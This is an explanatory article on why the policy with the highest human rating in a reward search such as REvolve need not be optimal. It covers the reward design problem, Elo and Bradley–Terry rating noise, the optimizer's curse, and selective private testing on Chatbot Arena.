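# Why the policy that people rate highest in a reward search need not be the best one

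## What is human-assigned fitness, and what does a reward search select with it?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. An agent, such as the control software of a simulated car, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many thousands of steps, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The result is a policy, a trained rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. Somebody has to write the reward function, which is the formula or code that computes the reward.

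Writing a reward function for driving is hard. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated car to drive smoothly for 1,000 steps without crashing, near the middle of the road and at 9.0 to 10.5 metres per second. At each step, the policy picks one of 33 steering angles and sets the throttle on or off. A reward function for this task might add points for the right speed and subtract points for collisions and jerky steering. The engineer then has to decide how much jerky steering should count as much as one collision, and there is no obvious answer. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey by Booth and colleagues in which 92% of researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the rewards they ended up with were sub-optimal.

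A reward search automates the trial and error of designing a reward function. A language model or an engineer proposes many reward functions, a learning algorithm trains one policy on each, and the search keeps the reward functions whose policies score highest on a separate measure called fitness. The reward function scores single actions while the policy is still learning, whereas fitness scores the finished policy, usually from rollouts, which are recorded runs of the policy in its environment. In the driving task of Hazra and colleagues, evaluators see a rollout as a video clip of 30 to 40 seconds. Human-assigned fitness is a fitness score that comes from people's judgements of such clips.

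### The reward design problem

The distinction goes back to *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), which was motivated by evolution. Evolution selects only for reproductive success, yet animals find many other things rewarding, such as play and exploration. Singh and colleagues asked which reward function would give a learning agent the highest fitness, and answered the question for a toy world by trying every candidate.

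Their agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained one unit of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry only, so it penalized thirst, which the fitness function ignored. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst also penalized thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and some reward functions that rewarded quenched thirst more produced agents that drank a great deal and ate too little. So a good reward function need not resemble the fitness function, and the only way to judge it is to train an agent on it and measure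 the agent's fitness.

Hazra and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both start from a four-part version of this problem, which they credit to Singh and colleagues. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *STRIDE*, a later system for humanoid robots, give a clear wording of it. The parts are:

- the world model M, which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, and a transition function that fixes how actions change states (for the car, the driving simulator);
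- the set of reward functions ℛ from which the designer may choose;
- the policy learner A_M, an algorithm that takes a reward function R and returns a policy A_M(R);
- the fitness function F, which gives a policy its score.

The task is to find the reward function whose policy has the highest expected fitness:

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(A_M(R))\big]$$

The expectation averages over chance, such as the random start of a training run or the traffic the car happens to meet in one rollout. The newer systems make one change from the original by scoring the policy after training, whereas Singh and colleagues scored an agent's whole life, including its clumsy early period.

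The formula doesn't specify where F comes from. In most systems, code computes it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, builds 14 published methods into one framework. Most of the 14 rank their candidates by a benchmark score, and a couple use the judgment of a language or vision model. REvolve is the paper's example of ranking by human preference, but in the paper's experiments it too uses a coded benchmark score. It was the strongest of the six published methods compared there, except on one suite of humanoid tasks. That result is therefore evidence about REvolve's search procedure, but provides little evidence about human ratings.

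People are involved because of what Hazra and colleagues describe as a chicken-and-egg problem: a designer who could code a good fitness measure for driving could about as easily have coded a good reward function. The driving score they coded for comparison illustrates the difficulty. It gives −1 for a collision. Otherwise it averages a speed score, with full marks between 8 and 11.5 metres per second, and a distance score, with full marks within half a metre of the planned path. It leaves out smoothness, although the task description asks for smooth driving. A person who watches the clip will notice if the car twitches from side to side.

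### REvolve, step by step

The search begins by giving GPT-4 the task description and a list of the variables that the simulator exposes, including speed, collisions, distance to the nearest point of the route and the last four steering values. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as Python code, each a sum of components such as a speed term and a smoothness term. A learning algorithm then trains one policy on each function, for 500,000 steps in the driving task. Training took about 50 hours per generation on 16 high-end graphics processors, so Hazra and colleagues ran the whole search with only two random seeds.

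Ten evaluators per generation then watch 20 pairs of clips each. They pick the better clip in each pair or declare a tie, and they tick boxes for what they liked and what needs work. Over seven generations, they make 10 × 20 × 7 = 1,400 judgements for 7 × 16 = 112 trained policies. A rating formula converts the picks into one fitness number per policy.

REvolve stores the policies in 13 sub-populations, or islands, that evolve mostly separately, with occasional migration between them. The first 16 policies enter at random. Each later candidate stays only if its fitness is at least its island's average. Hazra and colleagues chose the average rather than the maximum to keep some variety. Sixteen policies over 13 islands is barely more than one each, so in the early generations the average a newcomer must reach will often be the rating of one or two policies.

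The search creates each new reward function by mutation or crossover, each with probability one half. In a mutation, GPT-4 rewrites one component of a single parent. In a crossover, it combines components from two parents. The search draws a sub-population at random, favouring high average fitness, and then draws the parents at random, favouring high individual fitness. The prompt to GPT-4 contains the parents' code, their fitness scores, statistics on each reward component during training, and the evaluators' comments.

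Hazra and colleagues print a mutation that shows how evaluators' comments can change a reward function. Evaluators had approved of a car's collision avoidance, lane keeping, speed and turning, but had marked its steering as not smooth enough. The old reward function contained a bonus of the form exp(−τ · s/0.1), where s is the standard deviation of the last four steering actions and τ is a constant. GPT-4 squared the ratio, which gives exp(−τ · (s/0.1)²). With τ = 1, the bonus for a gentle wobble of s = 0.05 rises from 0.61 to 0.78, while the bonus for a violent one of s = 0.2 falls from 0.14 to 0.02, so the new formula reduces the bonus less for small corrections and more for swerving. Finding out whether the resulting policy steers better requires training it and showing evaluators another round of clips.

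The loop stops after seven generations, or earlier if a policy reaches the rating of a human driver. REvolve then returns the policy with the highest fitness in its database.

### From picks to ratings

The rating formula is the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Every policy starts at 1500. Before a comparison between policies A and B, with ratings σ_A and σ_B, the formula gives A an expected score between 0 and 1:

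$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\sigma_B - \sigma_A)/400}}$$

After the comparison, A's rating changes by the difference between what happened and what the formula predicted:

$$\sigma_A \leftarrow \sigma_A + K\,(f - E_A), \qquad K = 32$$

Here f is 1 if the evaluator preferred A, 0 if the evaluator preferred B, and 0.5 for a tie. B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction.

Suppose an evaluator compares a new policy rated 1500 with an established one rated 1600. The exponent is 100/400 = 0.25, and 10 to the power 0.25 is about 1.78, so the new policy's expected score is 1/2.78 = 0.36. If the evaluator prefers the new policy, its rating rises by 32 × (1 − 0.36), or about 20.5 points, to 1520.5, and the established policy's rating falls to 1579.5. If the evaluator prefers the established policy, the new policy loses only 32 × 0.36 = 11.5 points and ends at 1488.5. If they tie, the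 new policy gains 4.5 points. An upset therefore changes the ratings more than an expected result does. Between two new policies rated 1500, one person's single choice raises the winner's rating by 16 points and creates a gap of 32.

Pairwise comparisons have a practical advantage over marks out of ten. The policies improve from driving badly in the first generation to driving fairly well in the last, so a person giving marks would have to keep adjusting their idea of a seven. Hazra and colleagues avoid this by pairing clips across generations as well as within them, and they update every policy's rating at the end of each generation, so old judgements stay useful.

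However, Elo ratings are only relative. A policy rated 100 points above another has an expected score of 0.64 against it, wherever the two are on the scale. A rating of 1580 alone doesn't show how well a car drives, because it could belong to a superb driver compared with strong ones or a poor driver compared with worse ones. Hazra and colleagues use the coded score in their progress charts for this reason, explaining that Elo ratings from separate searches are comparable only if someone compares the policies directly. They had new evaluators do this for the final ranking.

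### What the ratings do, and what they leave alone

Eureka, the system that REvolve was designed to improve on, is simpler. In each round, GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, a learning algorithm trains a policy on each, and a coded fitness function scores the policies. Eureka keeps only the best reward function from the round. GPT-4 then receives this function with a summary of how its components behaved during training, and writes 16 variations on it. The overall best changes only when a new candidate beats the old best score. A search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches per task.

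The reward functions in a single round of search can produce very different policies. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reproduces one round of Eureka on a task in which a robot arm has to press a button. A language model wrote eight reward functions, all of which were runnable code for the task and passed the initial checks. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. The scorer was a coded success test, which is probably good enough for pressing a button.

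Hazra and colleagues object that, by keeping only one winner, Eureka throws away useful material and lets the search settle too early. This objection is to Eureka's search method, not its need for a coded fitness function. Eureka can also use human input. Hazra and colleagues ran a version of it on human ratings, and Ma and colleagues let a person replace the automatic summary with written comments, then had 20 users compare the outcome. Although REvolve and Eureka search differently, both return the candidate with the top score.

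Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of fitting chatbots to human preferences, uses people's judgements differently. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes it, developers first train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will like. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They use a reward model because people couldn't grade every answer that training generates. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, each training step can push the language model a little further towards that kind.

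In REvolve, each policy trains on a reward function written in readable Python, not on the ratings. The ratings determine which reward functions stay, which become parents, and which policy is chosen at the end. Their only other use is in GPT-4's prompt, alongside the evaluators' comments. A policy therefore can't learn to please the evaluators in the way a chatbot can learn to please its reward model. This weakens the influence of wrong ratings but doesn't remove it. Some of the 112 policies will look better in a clip than they are, and a search that keeps high scorers will tend to keep those. The comments have a slower effect, because over seven generations GPT-4 keeps rewriting the code towards what evaluators have praised.

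Hazra and colleagues also claim that their method needs far less data than RLHF. It used only 1,400 judgements, which they compare with a video-classification dataset of 650,000 clips, a stand-in for the data that a reward model for driving videos would need. Nobody trained such a model for the comparison, so the claimed saving is an educated guess.

### Three numbers for one policy

Hazra and colleagues write that the returned policy is "the best policy in the reward database according to human-assigned fitness scores" but "not necessarily the optimal policy". They do not elaborate. Earlier in the paper, they define the optimal policy as the one trained on R*, the reward function with the highest expected fitness among all reward functions. By that definition, the returned policy could fall short even if the evaluators judged driving perfectly. A designer who wants a good car also has to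 consider whether the evaluators' judgement is the right thing to maximise.

It helps to keep three quantities apart.

**V**, the true objective, is how well the policy does what the designer wants, including where no rater sees it. For the car, V includes how it behaves at a crossing that never appeared in a clip and around a pedestrian who was out of frame.

**H**, the expected rating, is the fitness that the policy would get from unlimited judgements by the same kind of rater on the same kind of clip. It depends on the set-up, so longer clips, another camera angle, or professional driving instructors in place of volunteers would each give a different H for the same car.

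**Ĥ**, the measured rating, is the fitness computed from the judgements that the experimenters collected. It is the only one of the three available to the search.

A policy's rating is too high by Ĥ − V, and that error splits in two:

$$\hat{H} - V = (\hat{H} - H) + (H - V)$$

The difference Ĥ − H is due to chance in which evaluators saw the policy, which of its rollouts they saw, and which opponents it drew. The difference H − V is evaluator error, meaning whatever this kind of rater would get wrong about this kind of clip no matter how many raters there were. The equation is true by arithmetic because H is added and then subtracted, so it holds however large either difference is and whether or not the two are related.

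The subtraction needs all three numbers in the same unit, and raw Elo ratings are not in the units of V. One solution is to imagine a judge who knows everything the designer cares about and compares the same policies. V is then the rating that this judge's verdicts would produce, with one reference policy fixed at 1500 on every scale. Another solution is to map the ratings onto an outside measure of driving quality. Any such subtraction below assumes that somebody has done such a mapping. REvolve doesn't need one because it uses only the policies' ranking.

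An example with invented numbers, on a scale from 0 to 100, shows why the split between chance and evaluator error matters. Car A brakes late at busy crossings, which the clips seldom show, so its expected rating is H = 70 although its true value is V = 60. It also happened to face easy opponents, which raised its measured rating to Ĥ = 78. That rating is 18 points too high, 8 from chance and 10 from evaluator error. Car B has V = 68, H = 69 and Ĥ = 66. The search returns car A, which has the higher measured rating but the lower true value.

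More judgements would shrink the 8 points towards zero but would not change the 10. With unlimited judgements, car A would still win by 70 to 69. If the evaluators had instead overrated both cars by the same 10 points, car B would have won by 78 to 70, because only errors that differ between candidates can change which one the search picks.

The split describes candidates that exist. It has no term for a better car whose reward function GPT-4 never wrote.

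## Would the winner be optimal if the human ratings were exact?

Exact ratings would not make the winner optimal. If REvolve's evaluators had unlimited time, so that every measured rating Ĥ equalled the expected rating H, the search would still return only the policy with the highest H among the 112 it trained. How far that policy falls short depends on what "optimal" means and on how good the reward functions GPT-4 never wrote would have been.

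### Two meanings of "optimal"

Hazra and colleagues define the optimal policy as the one trained on R*, which maximises a fitness that people supply. They write π* for both this policy and the one the search returns, which may be why they warn that the two can differ. Under this definition, the evaluators can't be wrong about what good driving is, because their expected rating is the standard. A car that brakes late at crossings they never saw still counts as good if they like it. The returned policy can then fall short only because of chance in the ratings, which exact ratings would remove, or because of the search and the training.

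A designer who means to put the car on a road has a different goal, V. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argued that a reward function is only evidence of what its designer wants, written with particular training scenarios in mind. On a new kind of terrain, an agent can follow the reward function exactly and still do something the designer never wanted. They proposed that the agent should infer the true objective from the reward function and the scenarios it was written for, and then plan cautiously. They wrote about reward functions, but a rating of a 30-second clip is similar evidence, since it records what people liked in the situations the clip showed.

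For this designer, the shortfall has two parts. Let C be the set of trained policies, π̂ the one that the search returns, and V_max the highest true value that any reward function could have produced. Then

$$V_{\max} - V(\hat{\pi}) = \Big[V_{\max} - \max_{\pi \in C} V(\pi)\Big] + \Big[\max_{\pi \in C} V(\pi) - V(\hat{\pi})\Big]$$

The first bracket is the loss from the search never producing the best policy, and the second is the loss from choosing wrongly among the policies it did produce.

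Of the two invented cars, car A has V = 60 and H = 70, and car B has V = 68 and H = 69. A third car, C, has V = 80 and H = 79, but GPT-4 never wrote its reward function. With exact ratings, the search returns car A. By the definition of Hazra and colleagues, car A is 79 − 70 = 9 points short of optimal. By the designer's definition, it is 20 points short, 12 because the search never produced car C and 8 because the evaluators preferred car A to car B. If the evaluators judged exactly as the designer would, so that H = V, the search would return car B, which is 12 points short by both definitions.

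### The reward functions nobody tried

Any Python program that turns the simulator's variables into a number is a candidate reward function, so the number of candidates is unlimited, and REvolve samples 112 of them. Even similar reward functions can produce policies that perform differently. As a baseline for the driving task, Hazra and colleagues fixed four reward components (position, smoothness, speed and distance to obstacles) and varied only their weights. The policies from the 17 settings they list scored between 0.256 and 0.653 on the coded driving score. Equal weights scored 0.603, better than most of the others.

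If GPT-4 wrote each of the 112 reward functions independently, the chance that none would be among the best 1% it can write would be 0.99 to the power 112, or about 32%. For the best 0.1%, the chance would be about 89%. REvolve does better than independent draws if building on earlier successes works, but it can't produce an idea that GPT-4 would never have.

The obvious remedy is to try more candidates, but training a policy on each one takes a lot of computing time. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this in *EvoNav*, a reward search for robots that move through crowds, by screening candidates quickly. Their search first checks whether a reward function ranks recorded journeys sensibly, with success above progress and progress above collision, which takes minutes on an ordinary processor. It then refines the candidates by training small, quick policies on them, and trains full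 policies only in the last few rounds. With pedestrians behaving randomly, the resulting robot reached its goal in 93.2% of runs, against 86.7% for Eureka. These success rates were measured by code rather than rated by people, and the quick tests are proxies too, so they can reject a reward function that would have trained well. Such tests can also be too lenient to save any training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested whether each reward function gave an expert demonstration more reward than random behaviour, and this check rejected none of about 600 candidates.

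### Greedy and population search

With a fixed budget, the result depends on how the search uses it. A greedy search such as Eureka builds each round on one reward function, and *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can go wrong. If the best candidate from round three is worse than the best from round two, Eureka still shows the language model only the round-three candidate when it asks for round four. The search can return the round-two winner at the end, but it no longer builds on it. It also cannot reuse an excellent component, such as one for steering, from a discarded candidate.

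REvolve keeps a population to avoid both problems. Hazra and colleagues compared it with a version of Eureka that also used human ratings and comments and had the same training time, so the search method was the main difference. In the final comparison by new evaluators, REvolve's driving policy had an Elo rating of 1575 and Eureka's had 1499. By the Elo formula, this 76-point gap gives REvolve an expected score of 0.61 in a direct comparison. The gap was 72 points for a robot hand opening a door and only 29 for humanoid running, where the expected score is 0.54. REvolve also had higher coded scores than Eureka on all three tasks.

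They also ran the driving search with only crossover or only mutation, its two ways of making new reward functions. Crossover alone did better than mutation alone, and using both did better than either. This fits the idea that good components are scattered over several candidates, since crossover is the operation that combines them. But all three versions kept a population, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of having one.

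Each search used only two random seeds, so both runs of REvolve would beat both runs of Eureka one time in six even if the methods were equally good. The agreement across three tasks makes luck a less likely explanation, but the size of the advantage remains uncertain.

Chang and colleagues report a larger comparison on six simulated robot tasks, using only coded measures. They rescaled the scores so that 0 is the result of training on a bare success signal and 1 is the result of training on a reward function written by the simulator's researchers. Eureka averaged 1.46 and REvolve 1.85. On one task, making a four-legged robot run, REvolve scored 4.43 in the task's own units, below both Eureka's 6.59 and the hand-written reward function's 6.33. So using a population helps on average but can still do worse on a particular task.

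Chang and colleagues' search averaged 2.49 and beat both older methods on all six tasks. They were testing their own method, so the margin deserves some caution. But the same coded measure chose the reward functions and graded the results, so errors in human ratings can't explain the difference. If a later search finds a better reward function by the same measure, the earlier search had not found the optimal one.

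### Six methods on equal terms

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that REvolve was the strongest of six published methods on most suites. The comparison covers 21 robot tasks, with 5 or 10 searches per method on each task. Nearly every search trained 40 policies, from five rounds of eight reward functions. REvolve ran with 3 islands instead of 13, because with 13 most islands would have had only one member.

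The coded score that replaced human ratings in REvolve's searches was the reward function supplied with each simulator or, on the robot-arm suite Meta-World, a flag recording whether the task succeeded. The comparison shows how a search performs when its scorer makes no human mistakes. It shows this most clearly on Meta-World, where the same flag was also used to grade the final policies.

Even with exact ratings, no method found the best reward function on every task. The study's own recipe, assembled from simple choices, outperformed REvolve overall with the same number of trained policies. REvolve had the highest average on only 2 of 20 tasks, excluding one on which every method reached the maximum. The other five published methods were hard to tell apart.

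Later rounds brought less and less improvement. According to the researchers, this is because most of the reward functions are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights without changing the structure. Hazra and colleagues likewise saw REvolve's gains level off by the fifth of its seven generations. A search may level off only because it has run out of changes that the language model tends to propose, so a plateau does not show that it has reached R*.

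Dividing the same number of candidates into rounds differently didn't help much either. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports Eureka runs that generated 16 candidates in a single round, one at a time over 16 rounds, or in some split between the two. The number of rounds made no clear difference on seven of ten Meta-World tasks. On three of the harder tasks, a single round did worst, so feedback from earlier candidates was useful when the first attempts hadn't solved the task.

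The researchers also switched on 30 design choices, mostly one at a time, in up to three existing methods on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the training snapshot that earned the most reward under the candidate's own reward function;
- giving the language model its feedback in summarised form;
- scoring policies by task success;
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its conversation.

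Searching on two islands and keeping 16 survivors were both on the list of 30, and neither showed a clear benefit. This seems at odds with REvolve's strong results. Islands may help only in combination with REvolve's other parts, or its advantage may come from something else, such as crossover. The benchmark supports REvolve as a whole but doesn't show which part makes it work.

### A good reward function can still produce a bad policy

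Even exact ratings of policies can misrank the reward functions that trained them, because training involves chance and REvolve trains one policy per reward function. Suppose policies trained on reward function P average 75 and those trained on Q average 70, but the single run on P goes badly and gives 66 while the run on Q goes well and gives 78. With exact ratings, the policy from Q wins. If the designer uses that policy itself, this is the right choice, because it is the better of the two. But if the designer retrains on Q, for a new car or a new town, the expected result is 70, and P would have been the better choice.

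Such swings are realistic. On a task where a robot hand must turn an object, Chang and colleagues report an average score of 4.93 for Eureka, with a standard deviation of 2.32 across runs. They retrain the winner of their own search on five seeds before reporting its score, which gives a fairer estimate of the reward function's quality. Doing this for all 112 candidates in REvolve would require five times as much training.

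The ranking of reward functions also depends on the learning algorithm. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) reused Singh and colleagues' grid world of hunger and thirst. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked these by the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry. Then they lowered the discount factor, a setting of the learning algorithm that fixes how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones, from 0.99 to 0.8. The rank correlation between the old and new orderings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Two reward functions picked at random kept their order roughly 54 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

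Booth and colleagues also tested 107 reward functions with four learning algorithms. For five of the six pairs of algorithms, the best reward function for one was not the best for the other. One reward function scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. They had picked it for this extreme gap, and when they ran it 30 more times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000.

These results probably overstate the problem for a system like REvolve. They come from one small grid world. Averages over ten runs are noisy, and noise pulls a rank correlation towards zero. The score also adds up success throughout training, so it penalises slow learning, whereas REvolve scores only the finished policy. A strong learning algorithm may also depend less on the reward function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses a modest algorithm for Meta-World because a stronger one solves several of the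 tasks under almost any reasonable reward.

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Success was again measured by an exact count of steps without hunger. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 had earlier tried one that did clearly better under at least one of three standard algorithms. Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward function that was wrong for the task in at least one layout. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The agent adds up its rewards over time, so the best plan under these numbers is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks like a sensible mark for its state.

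Trial and error of this sort is the norm. In one survey, 92% of practitioners reported it, though only 24 answered. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) also found it in all eight driving publications whose authors described their process. Only one of the ten papers it examined closely gave its reward function, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step in full, so readers of the other nine could not recreate the conditions under which the reward function worked.

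Hazra and colleagues define R* in terms of the learning algorithm, so a reward function that suits only one algorithm can still be optimal by their definition. This dependence matters when conditions change. They trained new policies on REvolve's best driving reward function in a simulated town with heavier traffic, where a full episode lasts 1,000 steps. These policies survived 135 steps on average, compared with 99 for policies trained on Eureka's reward function and the full 1,000 for a human driver. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the part of the policy that processes camera images sometimes fails to detect oncoming cars. If they are right, a better reward function alone would not have fixed the problem.

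## How much of a winning rating is luck?

REvolve's evaluators made only 1,400 judgements, so each measured rating Ĥ differs by chance from the expected rating H. For a policy picked at random, good and bad luck roughly balance out on average, but the highest measured rating tends to be too high because good luck helps a policy reach the top.

### Why the top score is too high

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where a company estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, the estimate for the chosen project will be too high on average. They called this the optimizer's curse, and it is also known as the winner's curse.

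In the simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate of their value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, although the option with that estimate is no better than the others. The average rises to 1.03 with four options and to 1.54 with ten.

The effect doesn't depend on the options being equal. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let w be the policy with the highest measured rating and b the policy with the highest expected rating. Then

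$$\hat{H}_w - H_w \;\ge\; \hat{H}_w - H_b \;\ge\; \hat{H}_b - H_b$$

The first step holds because H_b is at least as high as H_w, and the second because Ĥ_w is at least as high as Ĥ_b. The votes don't affect which policy is b, so the error on the right averages zero. The winner's error, on the left, therefore averages zero or more. The proof holds for any error distribution, as long as the ratings are unbiased.

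### How large the effect is

Estimating the size of the effect requires a model of the errors. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses one in which both the true values and the errors follow bell curves. The paper is about language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrites with the best automated test scores, but the same mathematics applies to ratings of driving.

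Let s be the standard deviation of the true ratings H across candidates, and e the standard deviation of the chance error in each measured rating. If the two are independent, the measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). The highest of K measured ratings then leads the average by

$$\kappa_K \sqrt{s^2 + e^2}$$

where κ_K is the expected highest value among K draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. Only part of this lead is real:

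$$\text{real share} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

A policy can get a high rating because it is good or because it was lucky, and in the formula each factor's share of the lead is proportional to how much that factor varies. The lead is all luck when s is zero, meaning the policies are equally good, and all real when e is zero, meaning the ratings are exact.

Adding candidates increases the winner's lead but doesn't change the share of the lead that is real. Going from 16 candidates to 112 raises κ from 1.77 to about 2.55, so the real and lucky parts of the lead both grow by 44%. A larger search therefore finds a better policy, but the policy's rating also overstates its quality by more.

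### An illustration with REvolve's numbers

Each judgement involves two policies, so 1,400 judgements give 2,800 appearances, or 25 for each of the 112 policies. If a policy wins about half of its comparisons, its share of wins over 25 appearances has a standard error of 0.5/√25, or 10 percentage points. Near even odds, one percentage point is worth about 7 Elo points, so the rating has a standard error of about 70 points. The general formula is

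$$e \approx \frac{400/\ln 10}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}} = \frac{174}{\sqrt{25 \times 0.25}} \approx 70$$

where n is the number of appearances and p the chance of winning each one. With this much noise, a policy that is truly 100 points better than another will still end up with the lower rating about 15% of the time.

The calculation also needs the true spread s, which we can only guess. Suppose s is 70 as well. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of about 99 points, and the best of 16 leads the average by 1.77 × 99, or about 175 points. Half of that lead, about 88 points, is real.

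Noise also makes the search choose a worse policy. With exact ratings, the best of 16 would have a real lead of 1.77 × 70, or about 124 points. Noisy ratings therefore lower the chosen policy's real quality by 36 points and make it look 88 points better than it is.

The result depends heavily on the guess for s and on the number of judgements, as this table shows for the best of 16 policies:

| True spread s | Appearances per policy | Noise e | Measured lead | Real part | Luck |
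|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 25 | 70 | 139 | 28 | 111 |
| 70 | 25 | 70 | 175 | 88 | 88 |
| 140 | 25 | 70 | 277 | 222 | 55 |
| 70 | 100 | 35 | 139 | 111 | 28 |

Luck matters most when the candidates are similar. This is likely late in a search, when most new reward functions are small changes to successful ones. Four times as many judgements would halve the noise. In the last row, this would lower the measured lead from 175 to 139 but raise the real part of that lead from 88 to 111.

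### When the assumptions fail

The estimate of 70 points assumes that the comparisons are evenly spread, the opponents' true ratings are known, and the judgements are independent. REvolve probably meets none of these conditions.

Policies from the last generation have had the least time to be judged. Each judgement compares two policies, so a generation's 200 judgements provide 400 appearances. If every comparison in the last generation paired a new policy with an old one, the 16 new policies would share 200 appearances, or 12.5 each, and the noise in their ratings would be about 98 points. Noisier ratings are more likely to be very high, so among equally good policies the winner is more likely to be one that evaluators have seldom seen. Earlier policies' ratings are less prone to this error because later comparisons can correct a lucky start.

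Uncertainty about the opponents' ratings adds little noise to a policy's rating if the policy meets many opponents. If each opponent's rating is also off by about 70 points, the noise rises only from 70 to 71 points with 25 different opponents, because their errors mostly cancel. With only four, it rises to about 78. Mismatched comparisons add more noise. A policy that wins 90% of its comparisons has a standard error of about 116 points, because beating a much weaker car reveals little about how good the winner is.

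Judgements are not independent if one evaluator consistently likes cautious driving, or if several evaluators watch the same lucky clip. Suppose five evaluators each judge a policy five times, with a correlation of 0.2 between each person's judgements. The noise then rises to more than 90 points. Ties reduce the noise, because half a win is less extreme than a win or a loss. If a fifth of the judgements were ties, and all were independent, the noise would fall to about 62 points.

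Errors that all candidates share don't add to the winner's curse. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher one is usually an overestimate. If the errors always move together, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, and the bias disappears. In pairwise comparisons, a lucky win for one policy also lowers another's rating. This increases the bias, but only slightly when there are dozens of policies.

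The bell curve is also an assumption. Suppose 14 of 16 policies drive almost equally well and two crash immediately. The two crashes increase the overall spread s, so the formula gives a large real share, even though the differences among the other 14 are mostly luck. Hu and Tang likewise found that the formula overstated the real share when their candidates included occasional disasters.

### Elo and the order of judgements

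The Elo formula adds noise of its own because it updates ratings one comparison at a time, which gives recent comparisons more weight than old ones. With K = 32 and near-even odds, each new comparison reduces the influence of all earlier ones by about 5%. This suits chess players, whose strength changes, but a trained policy doesn't change, so its first comparison is as informative as its last.

The order of results can therefore change a rating. Suppose a policy starts at 1500, faces opponents whose ratings all stay at 1500, and wins 13 of 25 comparisons. It finishes at 1442 if it wins the first 13 and loses the rest, but at 1577 if it loses the first 12 and wins the rest. Streaks this long are unlikely, but shorter ones have a similar, smaller effect.

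The Bradley–Terry model gives ratings that don't depend on the order of the comparisons. It uses the same curve as Elo for the chance that one policy beats another, but fits all the ratings at once to make the whole record of wins and losses as likely as possible. The policy with 13 wins therefore gets a rating of 1514 in either order. The fit also provides confidence intervals.

With 25 comparisons per policy, sequential Elo is only slightly noisier than a joint fit. An Elo rating has by then moved only about 70% of the way from 1500 to its true level. After rescaling for this, its noise is about 73 points, compared with 70 for a joint fit. The gap widens with more data. With 100 comparisons, the noise of a joint fit falls to 35 points, while that of sequential Elo is about 53 and does not fall with further comparisons.

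The 175-point lead in the illustration assumes a joint fit. On REvolve's sequential scale, the winner would lead by only about 124 points, because all the ratings would still be too close to 1500. That exaggerates the lead less, but the choice is slightly worse, as the winner's true lead would be about 86 points instead of 88.

### Human votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, provides evidence from a large number of human votes. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site first used Elo ratings and later switched to a Bradley–Terry fit.

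Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that some companies tested many private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best. They traced 27 private variants tested between January and March 2025 to Meta, which released Llama 4 shortly afterwards, and 10 to Google. A reward search selects in the same way, but among driving policies instead of chatbots.

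The paper simulates private testing by giving a family of variants an average score of 1200, generating votes and fitting ratings to them. Testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points compared with no private testing. A summary in the paper instead reports about 100 points from only 10 variants, so the simulation is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size. In another simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its developer could test several variants while the competitor submitted only one.

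They also ran a test with real voters in March 2025. They submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site's operators that they were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. A developer who published only the better copy would have gained 8.5 points over the average of the two, entirely by luck. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, but that gap may be partly a real difference in quality.

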